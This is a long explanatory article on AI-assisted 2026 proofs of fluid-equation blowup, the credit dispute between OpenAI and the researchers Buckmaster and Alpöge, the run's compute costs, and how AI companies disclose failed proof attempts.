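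That result is about mathematical texts in general, and experts can still check one short statement. If Hansen is right about the mismatch, C and D are still theorems, because Lean verified a proof of them, but that verification supports the 166 pages less than readers might assume. This matters to anyone who wants to learn the method from those pages. Lei and Ren's reworking is reassuring about the written argument, because they had to follow it closely enough to simplify it.

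### What happened to the unforced problem

The most important question that OpenAI's theorem left open was whether a fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, or "blow up", when no outside force acts on it. The question stayed open for ten more weeks. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved unforced blowup in three dimensions, with heavy use of AI and a Lean formalisation.

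Their proof starts from a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales, like the imaginary one that kept halving in size, and shows that an exact solution exists close to the approximation. The same idea shows that 2 has an exact square root. The square of 1.414 is slightly less than 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly more, so an exact root lies between 1.414 and 1.415, even though nobody can write out all its digits. For a fluid, the unknown is an entire flow, and the proof needs strict limits on every error in the calculation.

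Tao described this as one of the routes people had expected to work. He found the general strategy clear and the paper "technically human-readable", but thought it still needed work to become a properly written proof.

Work on the unforced Euler problem was further along. By the same date Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof and formalised it in Lean. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026), a companion to the September papers, follows Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach in a periodic box, building a sequence of smooth flows that satisfy the Euler equations more and more closely and converge to an exact solution.

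| Who | Equations | External force |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, 2023 | Euler | Rough |
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, 2024 | Porous media | All spatial derivatives bounded |
| Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, published 2026 | Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity | Rough |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster, 7 September 2026 | Porous media, Boussinesq, Euler | Smooth |
| OpenAI, 8 September 2026 | Euler | None |
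| OpenAI, 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes (C and D) | Smooth |
| Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, by 20 November 2026 | Euler | None |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November 2026 | Navier–Stokes | None |

Each of these theorems shows that some flow breaks down, but leaves open whether typical flows do. OpenAI's construction depends on a very precise balance, so it gives little idea of whether an ordinary swirl of water, as the equations describe it, would ever come near a singularity. It also doesn't settle what the equations predict after a singularity. Leray's generalised solutions continue past that point, but there may be more than one continuation. Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo had already found two different generalised flows that start from rest under the same force, although their force is singular at the start.

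### The prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the Navier–Stokes prize. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, the institute wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, announced no award either. The institute noted that it had written its rules when formal proof checking was much less developed, but it stood by their principles. A Lean certificate helps only with correctness, and those principles also concern "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

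The Millennium Prize rules require publication in a refereed journal or its equivalent, followed by at least two years for mathematicians to examine and accept the proof, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026). Only then does a committee of experts consider an award. A proof published in December 2026 could not win before December 2028. The only Millennium Prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, was awarded in 2010, more than seven years after Grigori Perelman put the first part of his proof online, and he turned down the money.

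It is also unclear who would receive the Navier–Stokes prize. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim it. A rule quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of Tao's social media server, allows the institute to honour earlier published insights that were crucial to a solution, and to include their authors in the award. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Their claim under this rule would depend on how much OpenAI's contracting vortex derives from their layers, or on whether the committee considers a different proof.

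## How did a rumour set OpenAI racing an Anthropic researcher?

The argument over credit for Navier–Stokes began before OpenAI published its proof. Most of what is known about it comes from the people involved, so the table lists the person or company that reported each step.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose word |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowup proofs for the Boussinesq and Euler equations | Buckmaster |
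| 22 August | Lean confirms the Euler proof | Buckmaster for the date; anyone can rerun the check |
| 28 August | OpenAI is training a new internal model by this date | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that two Millennium Prize Problems have fallen, and sets its model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 2 September | Alpöge contacts an OpenAI employee | Bubeck |
| 3 September | Buckmaster e-mails a mathematician at OpenAI | Buckmaster, who published the e-mail |
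| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check; Bubeck texts Alpöge and talks to Buckmaster | Both sides for the conversations, OpenAI for the check |
| 7 September, just before midnight | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their results, with Buckmaster's statement about OpenAI | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI releases its proof, and Bubeck and Altman reply to Buckmaster | Public record |

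OpenAI's dates are at least consistent with one another. An 88-hour run that ended on Saturday 5 September must have begun between Tuesday morning and Wednesday morning. If the dates are right, OpenAI started before Buckmaster wrote to the company on Thursday, so his e-mail can't have prompted the effort.

### The rumour

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for about a year on extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, and made most of their progress in August. They were still trying to turn an AI-generated proof into a readable paper when news of their work began to spread. By 2 September an analyst in Britain had told a colleague of Buckmaster's at New York University that Anthropic had solved a major open problem.

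Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour and posted what he found in an X thread, reproduced in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026). He had first heard it at third hand from an OpenAI employee. Another friend at OpenAI then told him that Anthropic had solved two Millennium problems, but later said this version was garbled. Nobody at OpenAI who was spreading the rumour could trace it to anyone outside the company. Glazer eventually learned that the original rumour was that Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem in geometry, to be true. Buckmaster and Alpöge had in fact proved a breakdown, and only for simpler equations.

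The most widely read version of the rumour came from Andrew Curran, who writes about AI for a large online audience. He predicted that Anthropic would announce "before the IPO", its first sale of shares to the public, that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes. The post got 3.4 million views over the weekend. Glazer's order of events suggests that Curran wrote it after Anthropic published its formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem on 4 September, which was too late to have started OpenAI's effort. OpenAI's staff had probably acted on an earlier version that fewer people had seen.

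Tao accidentally gave the rumour some support with a thread on 3 September about how AI might solve Navier–Stokes. It was so specific that Glazer briefly took it as a sign that something was going on. Tao then wrote that he was "not aware of any significant developments" and that the discussion was hypothetical.

A rumour that somebody has solved a problem suggests that the problem is within reach, but it doesn't reveal the method. The version of the rumour that Glazer traced would even have pointed OpenAI in the wrong direction, towards proving that flows stay smooth. But Buckmaster writes that Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had been passed to OpenAI. That information may have been more detailed than the rumour. Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used a force, because hardly anybody else was using that approach and he didn't think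 a model would find it within days from the problem statement alone.

OpenAI answers that it gave the two official versions that allow a force to some groups of agents and the unforced versions to others. Any team that tried all four versions would have tried forcing. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, defended OpenAI against the charge of training on the pair's work, but he also wrote that the company had pursued a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work". It is unclear how he knew. A dated log of the prompts would show whether OpenAI tried the forced versions from the start or turned to them after hearing more.

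### The e-mail of 3 September

In his e-mail, Buckmaster wrote that the rumour probably referred to him and Alpöge. He stressed that their work was a personal collaboration, not a project of either employer, and said they would soon post a paper and its formalisation. He didn't name the problem they had solved. The OpenAI mathematician replied the same day that details would help the two sides avoid competing, and offered computing power. On Friday OpenAI asked to meet that day. Buckmaster wanted to wait until the following week, and the agents finished on Saturday.

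OpenAI's announcement leaves out this exchange. It mentions a rumour that the company "later realized" was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, and says the company approached them on 6 September, after the Lean check. If the published e-mail is genuine, at least one mathematician at OpenAI knew who they were on 3 September, while the agents were still working. That person may not have told the team running the agents, and the e-mail would not have shown how far the pair had got. So Bubeck's later surprise that they had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes is believable.

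### Two accounts of the calls

On 6 September Bubeck texted Alpöge, and a screenshot of the message later circulated online. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck confirmed that the message was his first approach. In it, Bubeck wrote that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input", offered to share everything, including the prompts, and promised that "all the academic accolades" would go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. Alpöge asked which theorem OpenAI meant. Buckmaster then had two calls that afternoon with Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician, which Alpöge did not join.

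| Subject | Buckmaster's account | Bubeck's account |
|---|---|---|
| The offers | Either the pair would post Euler and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day, or Buckmaster alone would write the paper presenting OpenAI's result | The two sides brainstormed options, one of which made Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten Navier–Stokes proof |
| Alpöge's name | Bubeck said twice that he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship | He said "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee", but never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work |
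| Buckmaster's career | When Buckmaster said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" | Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press, and Bubeck asked why anyone would risk their career over them |
| Human involvement | OpenAI first claimed there was very little, but a whole team turned out to have worked on the problem | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics |

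Bubeck's and Buckmaster's accounts of Alpöge's authorship are closer than the headlines suggested. Both men describe a possible Navier–Stokes paper with Buckmaster as an author and Alpöge left out. Bubeck's denial concerns Alpöge's own work, the Euler proof, and in describing the offers, Buckmaster doesn't say OpenAI asked to remove Alpöge from it. They disagree about whether the proposal was acceptable. Bubeck thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He had also considered giving Buckmaster and Alpöge access to the internal model so they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but he didn't know how to do that with somebody from a competitor.

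This was an understandable worry for a company, but academics don't normally drop a collaborator because of who employs him. The offer would have been odd even without that condition, because it would have made Buckmaster lead author on a theorem he hadn't proved.

Alpöge wrote on X that he would have been happy to collaborate and didn't care about authorship of that step. He said he gave up on the idea after overhearing a loud conversation from the hallway, in particular an offer of a Millennium Prize if he was taken off the paper. Buckmaster connects the prize with the other offer, in which OpenAI would have said publicly that both men deserved it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company had offered to suggest them for the prize. Only the Clay Mathematics Institute can award it, so in either version OpenAI was offering a recommendation.

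Bubeck apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words", and said he had taken it back on the spot. He also described the call as hostile and said he had faced "a litany of slander". Buckmaster says there was also a second remark, to the effect that if he didn't want niceness, he didn't have to get it. Altman, who had talked to the team over the weekend, wrote that everyone had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". He had not been on the calls himself, and he had an obvious interest in saying so.

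OpenAI's own announcement supports much of what Buckmaster says about human involvement. The staff chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pass the best ideas from one group of agents to others. Bubeck could still be right that nobody on the team supplied any fluid dynamics. But "very little human input" at best describes the team's contribution of mathematical ideas, not its management of the search.

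TNW could not verify either account of the calls, and no independent body has examined them. The published messages don't show whether Bubeck meant the career remark as a threat or as clumsy advice, who told OpenAI about the pair, what exactly that person said, or when the first prompt about a forced flow went out. On 8 September OpenAI said that the pair's drafts in Codex were unlikely to have helped the model, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that by the evening of 9 September the company was calling any influence from Buckmaster's prompts of the previous two months "impossible".

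### Two releases in half a day

Buckmaster turned down both offers and did not answer a further request to talk on Monday. He released his result at 11:58 p.m. New York time on 7 September, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours later. So the Euler result appeared one day and the Navier–Stokes result the next, as the first offer had proposed, although Buckmaster had rejected it.

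At first OpenAI described its result only on a call with reporters. TNW pointed out that anyone could already check Buckmaster and Alpöge's Lean files, but nobody outside OpenAI had seen its proof. OpenAI published its paper and Lean code later that day.

The rush did little harm to the correctness of the pair's work, because Lean had checked the Euler proof more than two weeks earlier and they held back the one result it had not finished checking. It did hurt the writing, because they had meant to spend weeks making the papers readable. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". When he released the Euler paper, he said it could "only be described as AI slop" and apologised. He blamed outside pressure, and his account fits the timing, since four days earlier he had told OpenAI that the pair were deliberately not rushing out a Lean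 certificate with an unpolished paper.

OpenAI had even less time to write. It finished checking the proof on Sunday and published its long manuscript on Tuesday, with "OPENAI" as the only author. On 10 September an anonymous Belgian researcher objected in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that this byline leaves readers unable to tell who or what supplied the strategy and the intermediate steps.

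Haste may explain this, and why the manuscript doesn't mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but OpenAI had faced similar complaints about its ten results in August. According to eChai Ventures, three mathematicians told Scientific American that the company had not treated earlier research properly. One of them, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, thought the sphere-packing result relied on a 2016 paper of his. "They are running roughshod over the work of others who came before them," he said. OpenAI promised updates in line with standard academic practice. Five weeks later it was still not giving proper credit, either because it had not worked out how or because it had not made time.

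OpenAI could have waited, but might have lost its lead. Tao already thought the pair's method could be extended to Navier–Stokes. Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets and funds a prize for AI in mathematics, argued that the same result was only a few months away on consumer hardware and an ordinary budget. If he was right, OpenAI's spending got the theorem proved a few months sooner and deprived the pair of the chance to finish it themselves.

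### Was it a race between two companies?

OpenAI's attempt was a company effort, prompted by a rumour about Anthropic. Altman said so in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*: "We were curious if ours could do it too." The wording suggests that OpenAI thought Anthropic had already finished. For most of that week OpenAI was trying to match a result that didn't exist, and it found out only on 6 September that it was ahead.

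Buckmaster describes his work with Alpöge as a purely personal collaboration, with no agreement or official involvement from New York University or Anthropic. Alpöge also said his part was not institutional, and called it "mostly me and claude having a good time". The pair used Claude, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and, for writing and checking, OpenAI's Astra. Buckmaster paid for his group's AI tools from his research funds, and some of that money went to OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore competing with a customer who was using its products for the same research.

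Bubeck disputes how independent the work was. He says the pair admitted to using internal Anthropic models for the Euler proof, and that Alpöge's posts on X had made it look at least partly like an Anthropic project. If he is right about the models, Anthropic contributed something other mathematicians couldn't have bought, even if no manager had approved the project. Buckmaster's statement lists Claude but not which version, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about internal models. OpenAI also had some reason to associate Alpöge's work with his employer, because his earlier results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, had appeared as successes for Anthropic's models. But Buckmaster had explicitly told OpenAI on 3 September that this project was different.

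Anthropic could have cleared this up by saying whether it had known about the project and which models Alpöge used, but it seems to have made no public statement of its own by 10 September. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that Bubeck was "a really sweet guy" and that he was happy Bubeck's "week long collaboration" had worked out. Twelve minutes later Sholto Douglas of Anthropic posted almost the same words about Alpöge, with "week" changed to "year". The joke showed only that staff at the two companies saw themselves as rivals.

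It was mainly OpenAI that was racing. OpenAI thought it was competing with Anthropic as a company, but it was competing with a professor and a colleague who was a researcher at Anthropic. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the problem for its own sake, and hurried only to publish what they had once they knew OpenAI was working on it too.

Others were working on similar problems at the time. Within three hours of the pair's release, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech announced a singularity in the unforced Euler equations, found with a neural network after most of a year's work. Tao noted that a rigorous proof of its stability was still missing. Research groups can reach similar results in the same week without copying each other. AI companies were also racing to improve a known result about gaps between prime numbers. Tao recorded in a timeline of those days that the mathematician Stadlmann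 posted a small improvement to it on 31 August, and that by 3 and 4 September "various AI companies" were competing on social media to announce their own.

### Why the companies want such results

OpenAI had declined to claim the prize, and by its own estimate the effort cost several million dollars, more than the prize was worth. Its stated goal was to report on the progress of its models. A famous open problem suits that goal because nobody can have put the answer in the model's training data, and Lean can check whether the proof is correct.

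Ordinary test scores are easier to dispute than a solved maths problem. That same week Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its published figures for Astra several times within hours of the model's launch. Some new figures were better for Astra, and others were worse for Anthropic's models. OpenAI called the changes routine and pointed out that some of Astra's own scores had gone down. Customers can't easily judge such a dispute, but most people understand what it means to solve a problem that mathematicians had been stuck on for 90 years.

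That also makes these results good publicity, which was part of Tao's complaint. While the rumour was spreading, he warned against turning a productive problem into "a mere viral social media post advertising some benchmark progress".

Huamani (2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while "locked in steep competition with each other". Kahn estimated that Anthropic could raise around $100 billion. He cited a Financial Times report that bankers for both companies were lobbying for good credit ratings, which would let them borrow more cheaply to build data centres. A company that needs so much money has a strong reason to convince investors that it is the leader, and Curran's prediction shows that outsiders already expected mathematical announcements to serve that purpose. Still, there is no direct evidence that either company timed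 a result to suit its share sale. Buckmaster's release the night before is a simpler explanation for the date of OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI had reacted similarly to a rumour about Anthropic once before. In November 2022, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI had been considering a launch in March 2023, but it released ChatGPT before the end of November. That rumour was true, since Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude earlier that year and held it back for safety research.

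## What do AI companies disclose about how they find proofs?

Tao had accused AI companies of withholding their negative results and the process that led to their solutions. OpenAI published more about its Navier–Stokes run than his complaint might suggest, but it still left out much of this information.

Tao had made the first part of this complaint months before the quarrel over credit. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he welcomed efforts to create standard sets of test problems because mathematicians would no longer have to rely on companies that publish only their successes.

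### What OpenAI published about Navier–Stokes

According to OpenAI, the run went like this:

1. Staff set the internal model to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, a few other important problems and some easier ones. The agents worked in groups and could exchange messages within their group, run code and read a saved copy of the internet.
2. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B, which say that flows stay smooth, and others received C and D, which say that they can break down.
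3. Nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours.
4. Staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
5. The model was still in training, and staff switched the agents to a newer version when one became available.
6. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on to other groups.
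7. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

Buckmaster says that he first heard the claim of "very little human input", and that OpenAI showed him a prompt and told him the model had been given only the problem statement. He learned about the fuller process as he asked questions and Bubeck's colleagues sent corrections over their internal chat. Codex had written the prompt he was shown.

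A mathematician who believed the short version would expect to get a similar proof by typing a famous problem into the next public model. The longer version suggests that the result also depended on the number of agents, the Euler solution and the exchange of ideas between groups. Because the model changed during the run, even OpenAI may find it hard to tell how much each of these contributed.

OpenAI did not publish the model, the full prompts or the agents' messages with its announcement. It also didn't describe the approaches that failed, or how far the agents got on the other five open Millennium problems before staff moved the agents off them. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that credit depends not only on whether the proof is correct but also on who supplied the decisive idea and whether anyone can check how the proof was found. Lean can't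 help with those last two questions because it checks only the finished proof.

Later releases added little about this run. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, announced hundreds of new results from the same internal model, which the company was still "working to responsibly release". One of them was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI may have built on the September run to get this result, or it may have started afresh.

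The full record of the run would be too long for anyone to read. The Navier–Stokes work produced about 130 billion tokens, the units of text that AI models process, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Reading them all would take a person more than 700 years at 250 words a minute, day and night. But OpenAI already had a shorter record, the insights Codex had collected from each group, and a specialist in fluids could probably learn a good deal from it. OpenAI had also offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, so at least some of the record was fit for outsiders to see.

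### What the run cost

The company gave totals for messages and output tokens. Willison (2026) calculated that all 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. The table applies the same price to each part of the effort.

| | Navier–Stokes | All other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 2.2 million | 4.9 million |
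| Output tokens | 130 billion | 170 billion | 300 billion |
| Cost at $50 per million tokens | $6.5 million | $8.5 million | $15 million |

OpenAI therefore used more than half the tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Euler was one of them, but it needed only about 100 agents, so most of the 170 billion tokens were probably used on attempts whose outcome OpenAI did not report.

Published estimates of the cost range from about $2 million to $22.5 million. Kahn calculated the lower figure from OpenAI's statement to reporters that it had used at least 1,000 times as much computing as for some earlier results that had cost about $2,000. He cites other reports of $22.5 million, based on Astra's prices. Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine an estimate of several million dollars.

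These figures are more consistent than they seem. "At least 1,000 times" is a minimum, and $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes alone fits Bubeck's estimate. If the highest figure refers to the same 300 billion tokens, it works out to $75 per million tokens, so it may include the text the agents read as well as the text they wrote. OpenAI may have spent a different amount from any of these figures, because a public price normally includes a profit and a stronger internal model may cost more to run than Astra.

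Mathematicians can learn enough from the rough cost. Few university departments could spend $6.5 million on one theorem, so a problem that needs this much computing may still be out of reach for most people with an AI subscription, though it is within reach of a company that wants it solved.

### Twenty solutions out of how many?

Suppose a company announces that its model has solved 20 open problems. If the model tried 25, its success rate is 80%, and a supervisor should expect it to solve a similar problem that a student is about to start. If it tried 2,000, the rate is 1%, and the student probably has some time before the model solves the problem. At $500 an attempt, each solution cost $625 in the first case and $50,000 in the second. If the company publishes only the 20 proofs, outsiders can't tell the two cases apart.

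In his interview with Patel, Tao said that in systematic attempts on the Erdős problems, the models of the time had a success rate of "maybe 1% or 2%" on any given problem. He said the successes looked amazing on social media because the companies could try a great many problems and "just pick the winners". He knew of three attempts to run leading models on every Erdős problem at once. They had found minor observations and a few forgotten solutions, but no further solutions by AI alone after an early burst of successes.

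Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two metres in a dark mountain range. They clear all the low walls that people had missed, but they can't stop at a handhold halfway up a cliff and continue from there. He expected the same pattern with several hundred more prestigious problems. An AI system would solve some of them by luck and attract a lot of publicity. People would then try it on their own favourite problem, and the success rate would be back to 1% or 2%.

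Google DeepMind's two trials on Erdős problems roughly support Tao's figure, with success rates of just under 2% and about 2.5%.

On 2 September theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour from a mathematics blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten results in August, which would again give a success rate of 2%. The rumour has no named source. The rate could also be higher, because OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and may have had other solutions that it did not publish. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the $2,000 covered the tokens "needed to find solutions", which seems to leave out the attempts that found none.

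OpenAI did disclose how many problems it attempted for the October release. It tried about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and published results on 372, or 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried.

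This is well above Tao's 1% or 2%, but the two sets of problems differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much the models improved. Leech and colleagues also point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. Both rates could be accurate if the earlier problems were easier or better suited to the model. A success rate therefore means little unless the company also explains how it chose the problems.

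The number of attempts at each problem matters too. In January Litt told Epoch AI that the models of the day could probably settle some mildly interesting conjectures with "pass at 1 million", meaning that at least one of a million attempts would succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and more than 99% in 500. A company with enough computing power can therefore be almost certain of solving a problem on which its model nearly always fails, provided it can recognise a correct proof, which Lean makes possible. Mathematicians who get only one or two tries with the same model will usually see it fail and form a very different impression of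 it.

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. This suggests that ordinary subscribers will be able to solve many similar problems once the model is public. People could not have inferred this about the typical open problem from Navier–Stokes, which used 10,000 agents.

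Records of failures need the same detail. If one agent fails to solve a problem in three hours, thousands of agents might still solve it in three days, and a new version of the model might solve it faster. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved more of the 68 difficult Erdős problems when it had a larger budget. So a useful record would include the problem, the model, the date and the budget.

### How other releases compare

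Failures have become public most readily when someone fixed the list of problems in advance. The first round of First Proof tested models on ten unpublished research problems. According to The Sociable, the organisers tried models such as GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink, which produced a confident proof of every problem, but experts found that only two worked. The academics who ran the test published the failures along with the successes, and anyone who read only the two good proofs would have badly overestimated the models.

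OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems, including one it had believed was probably correct but later conceded was wrong. It also added an appendix of example prompts that imitated how its staff had worked with the models. The rules barred human mathematical ideas, so outsiders had particular reason to ask what the staff had typed.

Anthropic has disclosed more about some results than others. When it used Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, it reported spending $100,000 on tokens and released some of its prompts. According to Willison, one prompt told the model not to look for "low hanging fruit". The public account of its August work on the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis even gives the number of ideas that failed. But when Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis itself in November, mathematicians got only a short note and the Lean code, which reveal very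 little about how the proof was found.

| Work, 2026 | Problems tried | What outsiders learned about the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Erdős problems | 700 in one trial, 353 in another | Totals for successes and failures |
| First Proof's organisers, first round | 10 | Two proofs held up |
| OpenAI, First Proof | 10 | All ten attempts and examples of prompts |
| Anthropic, cryptography | A search for weaknesses, with no fixed list | Token cost and some prompts |
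| OpenAI, ten results in August | Not stated | Token cost of about $2,000 and explanations written by the model |
| Anthropic, zeros of the Riemann function | 1 | 650 failed ideas and about 60 agents in the successful attempt |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | All open Millennium problems and some others | Outline of the run, with totals for agents, messages and tokens |
| OpenAI, October release | About 4,000 | Average computing used, with prompts and summaries of the reasoning for ten results |

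Tao's word "refusal" is therefore too strong for the industry. Google DeepMind had published its failure rates months before he wrote, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted to failures on particular problems. But he was right about the announcements that had just attracted the most attention. The August announcement of ten results left out the number of attempts, and the Navier–Stokes announcement left out the results of the attempts on the other Millennium problems.

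According to SiliconANGLE, the August release included model-written explanations, but these are also a weak substitute for a record of the work, because a model can explain a finished proof clearly without mentioning the approaches it abandoned. Leech and colleagues make a similar objection to OpenAI's ten "reasoning traces" from October, which were compressed summaries of the model's attempts.

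AGMAI, the independent advisory group that OpenAI had begun to consult that month, published a clearer standard on 29 September. The standard, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. For each result, it asks a company to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks a company that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and to report how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

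OpenAI's October release, a week later, went some way towards this. The company gave the number of attempts and the average amount of computing, and its public revision history recorded three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs. But it supplied prompts and summaries for only ten of the 372 problems. A supervisor also can't tell from the total of 4,000 whether a particular problem was among the failures. Mathematicians would need a list of the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve.

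### Are there good reasons for withholding the rest?

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Rivals can train their own models on such reasoning, and the messages of 10,000 agents working on a Millennium problem would be unusually good training material. Competition is therefore a plausible reason to keep the full record private, but a weaker reason to withhold the prompts, which OpenAI had been willing to show to Alpöge, who worked for its main rival.

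Competition is an even weaker reason for keeping failures secret. A list of problems the model failed to solve contains no reasoning for a rival to copy. Anthropic could use the list to choose which problems to solve if it wanted to embarrass OpenAI, and investors would see what the model couldn't do shortly before OpenAI tried to sell them shares. A company may well care about both, but neither is a good reason for mathematicians to accept the secrecy.

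OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, comes closest to a safety argument. The company announced, without giving details, that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. It wrote that mathematical discoveries can have many applications and that it was still working out how to deploy these abilities responsibly. Cryptography is the obvious worry, because much encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Anthropic's search had already shown that a model could find cryptographic weaknesses.

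This could justify delaying a model's release or withholding a proof that would help somebody break a code, but not keeping quiet about failed attempts on fluids or geometry, which are no use to an attacker. OpenAI published hundreds of results 15 days later while still withholding the model, so it evidently thought it could decide the two separately.

A list of the problems an unreleased model failed to solve would soon be out of date. OpenAI's model was still improving, and a problem it failed to solve on 2 September might have been easy for the version its agents were using on 5 September. A supervisor who trusted an old list could give a student a problem that AI was about to solve. But a list with dates would still be more useful than none, and a second list a month later would show which kinds of problems were becoming easier. AGMAI would prefer companies not to test advanced mathematical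 problems on private models at all.

Mathematicians don't usually publish their failures either. Tao told Patel that the astronomer Kepler probably had many ideas he never published because they didn't fit. Journal editors want theorems, and most papers leave out the months spent on methods that didn't work. But mathematicians give talks, where someone in the audience can ask why they didn't try the obvious approach. Nobody can question the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes at a talk, and only OpenAI has their messages.

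## Will mathematicians stop sharing their ideas?

In the thread of 8 September, Tao wrote that mathematicians would have reason to stop sharing promising research directions with one another if a mere rumour could trigger a massive AI effort on a problem. He said this would reverse centuries of open science.

Auffinger suspects that mathematicians could safely share their ideas because turning even a full outline into a proof took so much work. A visitor who heard somebody's plan over coffee still needed months to prove the result. In biology, he says, new instruments produce valuable data, and researchers often keep a discovery to themselves until it is complete. If AI can turn an outline into a proof in days, the outline becomes valuable in the same way as that data.

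### When silence pays

Suppose a researcher has a promising approach to an open problem, and finishing first is worth 100 points. Alone, the researcher has a 40% chance of finishing, so keeping quiet is worth 40 points on average. Comments from colleagues raise the chance to 60%, which makes sharing worth 60. But word may also reach somebody with far more computing power, who finishes first and leaves the researcher with 10 points for partial credit. If q is the probability of this, sharing is worth

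60(1 − q) + 10q = 60 − 50q.

When q is above 40%, this is less than 40, and the researcher does better by staying silent. The threshold is the gain from comments divided by the loss when somebody else wins, here 20 ÷ 50. The numbers are invented, but the table shows how much the threshold depends on the researcher's situation.

| Situation | Keeping quiet | Sharing, if nobody else wins | Sharing, if somebody else wins | Silence pays when q is above |
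|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher described above | 40 | 60 | 10 | 40% |
| Student who needs to be first to have a thesis | 40 | 60 | 0 | 33% |
| Researcher who gets half the help from an AI model instead | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20% |
| Professor who mainly wants to know the answer | 40 | 60 | 40 | Never |

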